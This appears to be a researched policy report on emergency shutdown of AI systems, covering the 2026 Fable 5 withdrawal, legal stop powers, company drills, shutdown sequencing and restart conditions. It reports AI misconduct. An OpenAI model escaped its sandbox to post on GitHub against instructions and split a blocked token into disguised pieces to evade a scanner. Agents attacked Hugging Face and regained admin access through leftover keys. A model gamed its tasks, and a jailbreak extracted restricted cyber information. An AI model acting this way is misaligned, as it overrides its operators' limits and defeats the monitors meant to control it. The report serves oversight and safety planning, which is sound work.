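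A second check can justify a wider stop. If it confirms 90% of the real alerts and only 1% of the false ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first monitor's, an average day leaves 4.5 real alerts and 10 false ones. The harm prevented by stopping for a real alert then only has to be about 2.2 times the harm caused by stopping for a false one. The second check takes time and misses some real alerts, but the company can pause the individual task while the check runs.

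### How the government took Fable 5 offline

In June the US government ordered a far wider stop, based on evidence that Anthropic disputed. Relations between the two were already poor. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites Washington Post reporting that the government had approved access to Mythos for 111 organizations, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications company at the government's request, according to a person close to Anthropic.

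Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found prompts that got the model to provide restricted information about cyberattacks, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. He mentioned the finding, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading companies' models. At least five other companies had called officials by Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

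The rest happened on Friday, June 12 (all times are Eastern):

- **Early in the day:** Officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, an official told Axios.
- **1 p.m.:** The government called and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", according to a source at Anthropic.
- **2:30 p.m.:** That deadline would have passed.
- **About 5:30 p.m.:** Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls. The company gives the time as 5:21.
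- **About 10 p.m.:** Users lost access to Fable 5.

The two sides disagree about what led to the letter. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours" (quoted in Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

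People close to Anthropic say the government had not told the company of a national security threat before setting the 90-minute deadline. One of them denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Anthropic also says the government had explicitly approved the release. Both sides say Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. Officials seem to have taken this as a refusal, while Anthropic thought it was still discussing the evidence.

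Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts made a similar point in an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. But Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that a US official said the government had run its own tests. Officials also held that no other model on the market was as capable as Mythos. The government's letter to Anthropic gave no details of the concern, so the company had little to respond to.

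The order concerned only foreign nationals, but US export rules treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even if that person is in the United States. Anthropic therefore needed government approval to serve anyone abroad, any non-citizen in the country or its own foreign employees, and the letter warned of criminal and civil penalties. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tells AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need nationality checks. A developer with them could obey a similar order without cutting off its American users.

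The government forced Anthropic to withdraw a product, which is much easier than cutting off a system that resists. Anthropic controlled the interface and obeyed the order, and nobody had to hunt for hidden copies or stop agent programs on other companies' machines. The four and a half hours between the letter and the loss of access are a poor measure of how fast Anthropic can act, because its executives were still talking to officials after learning that the controls were coming.

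### Who has the legal power to order a stop

The government used export law because the United States has no law for stopping a dangerous AI system. Few other countries have one either. Of the forty instruments in Perez's survey, only seven contain binding stop requirements: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two South Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Three of these, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system in operation. The others target a service or its use. A Chinese regulator, for example, can order a company to suspend a chatbot service.

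The proportion depends partly on what Perez counted. Thirteen of the forty are US state laws about companion chatbots, and five are companies' own policies or pledges, which can't create legal powers. The survey also excludes rules for particular industries, such as a Texas law that requires officials to suspend the authorization of an unsafe self-driving vehicle. But adding more of those rules wouldn't give anyone the power to stop a general-purpose AI agent.

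| Law or bill | Who can stop what | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A human overseer can interrupt a high-risk system through a built-in stop | When the overseer sees a need | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | A firm using a high-risk system must suspend its own use | When it has reason to think the system presents a risk | Same dates |
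| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission can make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | When the Commission considers it necessary | Usable since August 2, 2026 |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | The head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown | To prevent imminent harm to life or body | In force |
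| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence, Article 12 | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system, and agencies can require suspension or recall | After a serious incident | In force since March 2026 |
| US, AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to stop a system | After a "covered incident" | Not passed |

The EU has the strongest public power over large models, but no authority can use the stop that Article 14 requires companies to build in. Under Article 93, a company that disobeys the Commission risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reports that outsiders don't know whether the Commission has used this power, because the AI Office publishes nothing about it. The power also covers only models on the European market, and the research model behind most of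 the July attack was never for sale.

In South Korea, a company can refuse an emergency request if it has "good cause". Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and no dedicated body runs it. A newer Korean law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how to carry out such a shutdown. Perez considers Vietnam's national law the most complete, because it gives duties to companies and powers to agencies in the same article.

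H.R. 9917 would let the Secretary act before the company has a chance to appeal. The Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then issue an order. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. Within 60 days of receiving the order, the company could also ask a federal appeals court to review it.

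The process under the bill would start more slowly. The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage, loss of control, sabotage of a shutdown, and an AI system hiding its actions from a monitor. The last three could justify an order before anyone is hurt. However, the text from the U.S. House of Representatives gives a company 15 days to report an incident, and the Secretary may not hear of it sooner.

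Other laws have similar reporting deadlines. The EU's AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems between 2 and 15 days to report, depending on the incident. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act allow only 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither of these two state laws gives the recipient of the report power to stop the system. The agents in July would have had administrative access to several clusters before even a 24-hour report was due.

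Ted Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass H.R. 9917 before the current session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (November 26, 2026). Otherwise it will lapse in early January, and Lieu would have to reintroduce it. Another House bill, which Baeza Garcia describes in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026), would require audits and transparency reports from leading developers. These could help officials recognize an emergency but would not give them the power to end one.

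The executive branch has relied on voluntary arrangements. An executive order signed a week before the Fable 5 directive explicitly did not authorize mandatory licensing of new models. In September, President Trump and several AI companies signed a voluntary accord on controls and audits. Perez found that the accord does not address halting a system.

Governor Newsom can use the September executive order to direct state agencies, but the California legislature would probably have to act before the state could shut down a private company's model. The British government rejected calls for a kill switch the same month, as Hale reports in *'You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026). The quotation in that headline ends with "created in the US", which suggests the main objection is that a British switch would do little about systems running elsewhere.

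### The case for a public power, and the objections

One argument for letting governments order the cutoff is that AI companies now judge their own emergencies. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, for example, a firm using an AI system must suspend its use if it sees a risk, but the firm usually can't inspect the model and depends on the provider for instructions and information. Both the firm and the provider may also lose money if the system stops.

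Coordination is another reason it is hard to cut off computing quickly, since an agent may depend on several firms that have no obligations to one another in an emergency. Perez compares this to the response to Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008. Antivirus companies, domain registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

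Perez also tried to measure how often legal authority is what is lacking. Two AI systems, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms and near-harms involving AI. Perez settled their disagreements under rules fixed in advance, then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental.

In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. In the other 241, a company, court or agency usually stopped it, and an automatic technical cutoff did so in only 32. Someone could have used an available stop in 340 of the 972 incidents without one. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez classified legal or institutional authority as missing in 506 and technology as missing in 126.

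These figures mostly describe deepfakes, biased scoring systems and similar harms, so the study supports a need for legal authority over AI in general but provides little evidence about agents like OpenAI's. The evidence it does provide points to missing technology rather than missing legal authority. The missing element was technical in 30 of 35 cases involving agentic systems, though only 6 of those 30 involved software agents and the others were mostly vehicles and robots.

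The classifications are also uncertain. In 80% of incidents, the two AI systems agreed on what had stopped a system, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and changed the classification of 5. Perez also chose to count harms from AI-generated content on platforms as legal gaps, which raises the legal share. The database contains reported incidents, so it probably misses many dangers that someone stopped quietly.

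Most objections to a public power come from what happened in June. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress hadn't designed export law for publicly accessible AI services. Dean Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration, couldn't tell whether the government was targeting Anthropic specifically or was just extremely hawkish. Critics also called the move a licensing system in practice, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that it could discourage companies from being open with the government about their models.

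A sudden stop also affects people outside the dispute. The signers of the open letter argued that the shutdown had taken the best models away from people defending computer systems. The British MP Al Carns said British hospitals had been piloting the model that "got switched off by a foreign government". Even under a better American law, foreign users would still depend on a decision made in Washington.

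Several critics of the June order still support giving the government some power to block or shut down AI models. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a "transparent, fair, clear" process that Congress writes into law. *The Once and Future Fable 3*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, says the dispute could hardly have been more stupid, but also argues that the White House needs to be able to have such a model taken offline.

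Perez proposes a power to give orders to compute providers, model-hosting services and the gateways between agents and their tools, but only to avert serious and imminent harm. Each order would have to:

- identify the activity to stop and limit the disruption to other users;
- state its reasons;
- expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary;
- set the conditions for resuming operation.

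Firms would also need to verify that an order is genuine, since otherwise anyone who could imitate an official could shut down a competitor. H.R. 9917 includes a right to appeal and a report to Congress but no expiry date. A narrow law with these safeguards seems better than no law, because the government stopped Fable 5 without one, and Anthropic had no clear standard or set procedure for challenging the order.

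### Company commitments and drills

A company's own staff will usually be the first people able to stop its systems, whatever governments do. Perez compared the main policies that four companies have published.

| Policy | What the company commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | Delay development and deployment as needed, in two of three scenarios about its competitors |
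| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (April 2026) | Withhold a model from deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Halt further development at the "Critical" risk level until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Microsoft, Responsible AI Standard (2022) | Describe how to roll a system back or turn features off, and how long each takes to reach every endpoint |

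The first three policies concern whether to develop or release a model, and none provides for stopping one that is already running. Microsoft's comes closest, but it calls for developers to describe a way to turn features off without requiring them to build one.

Companies have gone further than these policies. OpenAI's 30-minute rule applies to training runs and evaluations in progress. After the July attack, the company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Anthropic undid some of Mythos' training in February, after finding that the model was gaming its tasks, and froze some training environments in April. But the companies chose these stops themselves, and Anthropic disclosed its own only months later.

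Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, according to Axios. The seller claims the order to halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

RAND warned in July 2025 that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and that companies' frameworks handled escalation differently. It advised developers to write well-defined escalation protocols and test them in regular exercises. OpenAI has since set a threshold for one kind of alert, but that threshold doesn't cover when its cloud providers or customers should act.

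Exercises are useful because emergencies often begin when senior people are away. June 27, July 11 and July 19 all fell on weekends. The July 19 alert came at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based.

A company also has to decide how many people must approve a stop. Suppose four managers each have an 80% chance, independently, of answering a call within 15 minutes. If all four must approve, the chance of reaching them in time is 0.8^4, or about 41%. If any one of them can order the stop, the chance is 99.8%. But if each would wrongly stop a harmless system 2% of the time, and any one of them could act alone, the chance of a mistaken stop would rise to almost 8%. It makes sense to let one person pause a single agent or training run, and to require more approval for cutting off a model with many users.

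Someone with the authority to order a shutdown may not use it. Perez describes the death of a man whose clothing caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. For more than 20 minutes, people walked past a marked stop button that any of them could have pressed. A drill lets staff practice making the decision to shut a system down as well as carrying it out.

A realistic drill would start without warning, outside working hours, with one of the usual decision-makers unavailable. It would include the cloud company and at least one customer, because the order has to reach them too. Someone would record the time at each of the six steps. Some drills should turn out to be false alarms, so that staff also practice recognizing one within the 30 minutes.

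## Damage done by stopping, and how to restart

Stopping an AI system can do damage. If the wholesaler's staff cut off the invoice agent in the middle of a payment, they may pay a supplier twice. If an agent controls a chemical plant, cutting it off could cause an explosion. Responders can avoid much of this damage by taking steps in the right order, but that takes time, and some systems are too dangerous to leave running for even a minute.

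### What an abrupt stop breaks

Suppose the invoice agent pays each bill in three steps. It marks the invoice "in progress" in the accounting database, sends the payment to the bank, and then marks the invoice "paid". If someone kills the program between the second and third steps, the money has gone but the database still lists the invoice as "in progress". A clerk who takes over, or the restarted agent, may pay the bill again.

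At 50 invoices a minute, the agent spends 1.2 seconds on each. If 0.6 seconds pass between sending a payment and recording it, killing the agent at a random moment leaves a payment sent but not recorded half the time. Killing 10,000 such agents at once leaves about 5,000 unrecorded payments. The usual protection is to give each payment a unique reference number, so the bank can reject a second payment with the same number.

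Killing servers also interrupts other customers' work, because a model server usually handles many requests at once. If each server is handling 100 requests, responders who kill 1,000 servers to stop one agent interrupt 100,000 requests, nearly all of them harmless. Other companies' products may also rely on the model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early plan for restricting or withdrawing AI models after release, warns that a shutdown could break those products and, in certain industries, lead to deaths.

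The system may also have been keeping something else safe. Perez recounts how, in July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million liters of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed, and the air brakes slowly lost pressure. The train rolled into the town, derailed and exploded, killing 47 people.

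An AI model can have a similar role without responders knowing it. Hugging Face's software for sorting security alerts, for example, relies on language models. If an attacker and a defender rely on the same model, an order to withdraw it takes it away from both.

### What a stop cannot undo

Stopping an AI system does not undo the messages it has sent, the payments it has made or the records it has changed. The wholesaler's bank can ask another bank to return a payment, but the recipient may already have spent the money.

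OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) contains a harmless example. OpenAI was testing an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told it to post its results only in the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit work on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then submitted its work on GitHub.

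OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but contestants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited its method. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced one of them while another company was testing it on the same contest. Shutting down OpenAI's model could not have reversed that spread. The method was only a better way to train a small model, but a working cyberattack could have spread the same way.

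Perez proposes "deferred finality", a required delay before some actions become irreversible. A bank could hold a transfer before settling it, a storage service could keep deleted files recoverable, and a mail system could hold messages before sending them. The delay has to be longer than people take to notice a problem and act. With a two-hour hold, the wholesaler could cancel every payment from the last two hours. But OpenAI took almost eight days to detect its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so a two-hour hold would have expired long before then. Perez would limit these delays to actions dangerous enough to justify them, with exceptions where waiting would itself cause harm.

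Changed records are easier to repair if the wholesaler has a backup that the agent couldn't reach. But restoring an old backup also erases the legitimate changes made since then. If the wholesaler processes 2,000 invoices a day and restores a backup from eight days ago, staff have 16,000 invoices to check or re-enter. With a reliable log of what the agent changed, they could reverse only those changes.

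Physical damage may take even longer to repair. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts electricity to its own computing and shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Stopping the agent frees the electricity, but the plants need days to recover.

### Immediate and controlled stops

Engineers who design machinery have long distinguished between ways of stopping it. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories:

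- **Category 0** removes power immediately.
- **Category 1** keeps the power on while the machine comes to a controlled stop, then removes it.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

Cutting power immediately isn't always the fastest way to stop a machine. A heavy saw blade can keep spinning after its motor loses power, while a powered motor could have braked it. An abrupt stop can also be more dangerous than a slow one. Perez notes that escalators normally slow gradually when staff stop them, because a sudden halt can throw riders off balance.

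When a chemical plant shuts down, the order of the steps matters as well as the speed, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive materials under control. If operators cut all the power to a reactor whose chemicals give off heat as they react, the cooling pumps stop but the reaction continues, and the reactor may overheat and burst. Operators should first shut off the supply of chemicals, keep the cooling on until the reaction dies down, release the pressure and only then cut the power to the pumps.

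Plants have automatic safety systems for when operators can't act in time. Sensors detect a dangerous condition, and a separate controller moves the valves to safe positions. In a common design, the valves also move to those positions if they lose power or signal, which makes a sudden stop much less dangerous. An AI agent that runs physical equipment needs the same kind of backup, and the agent must not be able to alter the backup controller. In 2017, according to Perez, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers.

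A controlled stop can also work for a whole fleet. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it let planes already in the air continue to their next planned landing.

The EU's AI Act requires certain high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state", but Perez points out that the Act doesn't define a safe state. For the invoice agent, it would mean the agent can't start another payment, no payment is waiting to go out, and the database matches the bank's records. None of the laws in Perez's survey sets an order for shutting down an AI system.

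### A shutdown sequence for the invoice agent

The following order is a reasonable default for an agent whose operators have a little time.

| Step | What responders do | Why it comes at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Block new work | Stop sending invoices to the agent; pause its schedules and automatic restarts | Otherwise work keeps arriving during the later steps |
| 2. Remove the power to act | Have the bank refuse its token, then close its mail and database access | The agent's further decisions can no longer cause payments |
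| 3. Capture evidence | Pause the machine and copy its memory | The next step erases the memory |
| 4. Stop the agent program | End it on every machine | With the model gone but the program running, it might switch to another company's model |
| 5. Stop the model servers | Shut them down only if the model itself is at fault | Other customers get a little time to switch |
| 6. Clear queues | Cancel or hold jobs waiting at other services | The agent can no longer add to them |
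| 7. Confirm | Check the machines, the queues and the bank's own records | Earlier checks could miss delayed restarts and late payments |

Responders should change the order of the steps if a payment is about to leave a queue. For example, if the bank is due to release a batch in two minutes, it should hold the batch at step 2, when it blocks the token.

In step 2, responders should end access to the bank a few seconds before access to the database. The program can then record payments it has just made, which avoids most of the half-finished transactions. If responders suspect the agent of falsifying the database, they should end both at once and correct the records later from the bank's statement.

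Suppose the bank needs 10 seconds to start refusing the token, the database stays open for 5 more, copying the memory takes 8, and stopping the program takes 2. The first four steps then take about 25 seconds once new work has stopped. During the first 10 seconds, the agent could finish about eight payments from work it already had, but it could make none after that. Most wholesalers would accept eight more payments in exchange for accurate records and a copy of the agent's memory.

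### When to skip steps

Twenty-five seconds is too long to wait when an agent is copying a model's weights to an outside server. Over a fast enough link, the agent could copy out the trillion-weight model from the earlier example in 20 seconds. Responders should cut the connection immediately. If they can't, they should kill the program and accept the damage.

Responders can do most of the skipped work after the program has stopped, including cancelling queued jobs, replacing credentials and checking the result, although a queued payment may go through in the meantime. They can't recover anything that existed only in memory. An abrupt stop can also cut off transactions before they finish, and someone then has to compare the records by hand.

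If the agent might react to losing access, responders should, if possible, pause its machine before cutting off that access. Pausing may freeze a payment halfway through.

Skipping steps is much riskier when the agent runs physical equipment that has no safe backup. Before cutting off a plant's control system, operators need to know what will happen to the valves and pumps. If nobody knows, and the agent isn't causing immediate physical danger, it may be better to block its outside connections and have operators take over one function at a time.

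### Why a company may wait too long

Stopping a model with many customers is expensive, so its developer has a reason to wait for better evidence. O'Brien and colleagues described this problem in 2023. They noted that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and that Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days because it made things up. Few other products could have come to depend on either in that time. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would be less willing to withdraw a model once many products, some of them safety-critical, relied on it. Customers, shareholders and possibly even regulators might then press companies to keep it running.

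The earlier condition for a worthwhile stop, *p × H > (1 − p) × C*, makes this more exact. It means that stopping is worthwhile when the probability of a real emergency is above *C / (H + C)*. Suppose a stop would prevent $100 million of harm:

- At launch, a needless stop costs the company $1 million, so it should stop the model if the chance of a real emergency is above about 1%.
- A year later, a needless stop costs $25 million because many more customers use the model. The threshold rises to 20%.
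- If the company expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, it counts $10 million instead of $100 million, and its own threshold rises to about 71%.

Some of the damage can outlast the stop. Customers who switch to a competitor may not return, and a developer may fear that less careful competitors will overtake it. People also fail to stop when the rules are clear and they have much less to lose. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, but Perez cites a finding that they do so only about 3% of the time.

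The events of 2026 fit the prediction but don't properly test it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model was available through several cloud companies on the day of its release but offline within three days. Like Galactica, it had little time to become essential to anyone. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a report that Anthropic still resisted withdrawing it. The company disputed the evidence, so its resistance doesn't show that money was the reason.

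OpenAI's staff let the agents' test continue on June 27, although no customer would have noticed a pause. Misjudging the danger can delay a stop even when stopping would do little damage.

No company in these cases had to shut down a model that had been in wide use for a year. Companies may mostly stop new models because stopping them does little damage, as O'Brien and colleagues would expect. The reason could also be that new models are more likely to have undiscovered faults.

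Financial pressure can also work in the other direction. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in June, and Bove suggests that open hostility with the government could have obstructed the sale. After the model returned, competition pushed the company to offer it more widely. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made it untenable for Anthropic to leave its best model out of subscriptions. From July 20, Anthropic included Fable 5 in its more expensive plans. A second withdrawal would therefore probably harm the company and its customers more than the first did.

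Contract terms can reduce the pressure to restart too soon. A promise that a service will be available 99.9% of the time allows only about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, while Fable 5 was offline for more than two weeks. O'Brien and colleagues recommend exceptions for emergencies, so that a developer doesn't feel forced to bring back a dangerous model to avoid penalties. They also suggest agreeing on refunds in advance. These terms lower the developer's cost but leave customers without the service.

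### Fallbacks and manual work

Customers need their own plan for losing access to a model, as McEachran (2026) advises in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. O'Brien and colleagues list several fallbacks, including an older model, ordinary software and human operators. They suggest that developers arrange these with safety-critical customers before an emergency and write them into contracts.

Each fallback has its own weakness:

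- **An older version of the same model** is easy to switch to but may have the same fault. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a company refuses to restore earlier models until it has tested them for the same behavior.
- **Another company's model** is less likely to have the same fault, but it may not have enough capacity. Suppose the stopped model handles 60% of all requests, and the other models could each take on a quarter more work than they do now. They could absorb only 10 of those 60 percentage points.
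- **A downloadable model on the customer's own machines** doesn't depend on a provider's permission. Hugging Face used one to analyze the July attack. But a customer has to pay for suitable hardware before the emergency.
- **People** can work without any model, though usually far more slowly.

A developer could also keep the model running for a short list of hospitals and other essential users while cutting off everyone else. That makes a stop less harmful but also less complete. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, the company cuts off approved users as well because attackers might break into their accounts. In another, approved users keep access at first, and the model continues to misbehave.

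Manual work is realistic only if the customer decides beforehand what matters most. If a clerk can handle 20 invoices an hour, the wholesaler's 2,000 daily invoices would take 13 clerks working eight-hour shifts. If only 100 are urgent, one clerk can pay those in five hours. The clerk needs a bank login, an up-to-date list of suppliers' account details and some practice with the procedure, none of which should depend on the agent.

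Perez would legally require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to maintain a minimum level of service without AI, with the level set separately for each industry. A hospital would have to be able to decide which patients need care first, and a bank to authorize payments. Existing US rules for these industries cover backups and recovery but, according to Perez, don't require organizations to be able to work without AI. Both American shutdown bills would at least require someone to consider whether a stop might disrupt critical infrastructure.

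### Conditions for restarting

Restarting too early can repeat the emergency, so someone has to decide in advance what evidence is enough. The FAA's order grounding the 737 MAX set no date for its return. The agency lifted the order in November 2020, after 20 months, and required corrections, including new software and pilot training, before each plane flew again. The return didn't depend on the accident investigators finishing their work. Perez finds nothing comparable in AI law, which doesn't say who may approve a return to service or on what evidence.

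For an AI agent that has misbehaved, at least five conditions seem necessary.

Before restarting the system, responders need to understand the cause well enough to fix it and test the fix. OpenAI's leaders had the package store rebuilt in early July without knowing about the message board, and the agents got back in.

**They have replaced the credentials.** This includes every password, token and signing key the agent could have read, even if there is no record of it using them. OpenAI's agents regained administrator access on July 19 through leftover key material.

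Before restarting the agent, staff should rebuild the machines from clean copies of the software that predate the incident. A saved image of the agent's machine is useful as evidence but may contain whatever caused the incident. The wholesaler should also check the mailbox, because the message that set off the misbehavior may still be there.

**They have accounted for the copies.** A copy they missed, like the checkpoint OpenAI found on July 29, could still be running with the original fault.

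**They widen access in stages.** Suppose a remaining fault makes one task in 10,000 fail, and the system normally handles a million tasks a day. A full restart would cause about 100 failures on the first day. Restarting with 1% of the tasks would cause about one. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, staff need to run about 30,000 tasks, which takes three days at that level. If their monitor catches only half the failures, they need six days.

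O'Brien and colleagues also want outsiders to test the repaired model, and they set an "extremely high bar" for bringing back one that could cause a catastrophe. If nobody can reliably fix the fault, they say the developer should retire the model.

### The return of Fable 5 and of an internal OpenAI model

Fable 5 came back in stages, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On June 26, the government let a group of US organizations resume using Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Bove puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted its controls on June 30, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide on its own services on July 1. Access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft was to follow as quickly as possible.

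The new classifier blocks the reported way around the safeguards in more than 99% of cases, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. But it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed they were extremely strong.

It's less clear how much danger the repair removed. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including weaker ones, could produce the one demonstration attack in the report. If that's right, the classifier mainly satisfied the government's condition for lifting the controls. Anthropic restored access to vetted American organizations first and to everyone else five days later, rather than starting with a small share of the public and watching for problems. It had no credentials to replace or machines to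 rebuild, because Fable 5 hadn't broken into anything.

OpenAI's long-running model is a better example of restarting a system after it misbehaved. Besides the GitHub submission, the model had tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked it for using an access token, it split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program ran. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so checking single actions wasn't enough.

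OpenAI paused the model's internal use, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it until the user has checked the session.

Before restoring access, OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. It timed out before it could run, so the low rating may partly reflect luck. The test also couldn't reproduce the original situations exactly, and the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier actions.

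OpenAI then restored limited internal access. By July 20, after several weeks of use, it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards. The agents that attacked Hugging Face that month had run without a chain-of-thought monitor, so the company had safeguarded one risky use of its models while another continued without those protections.
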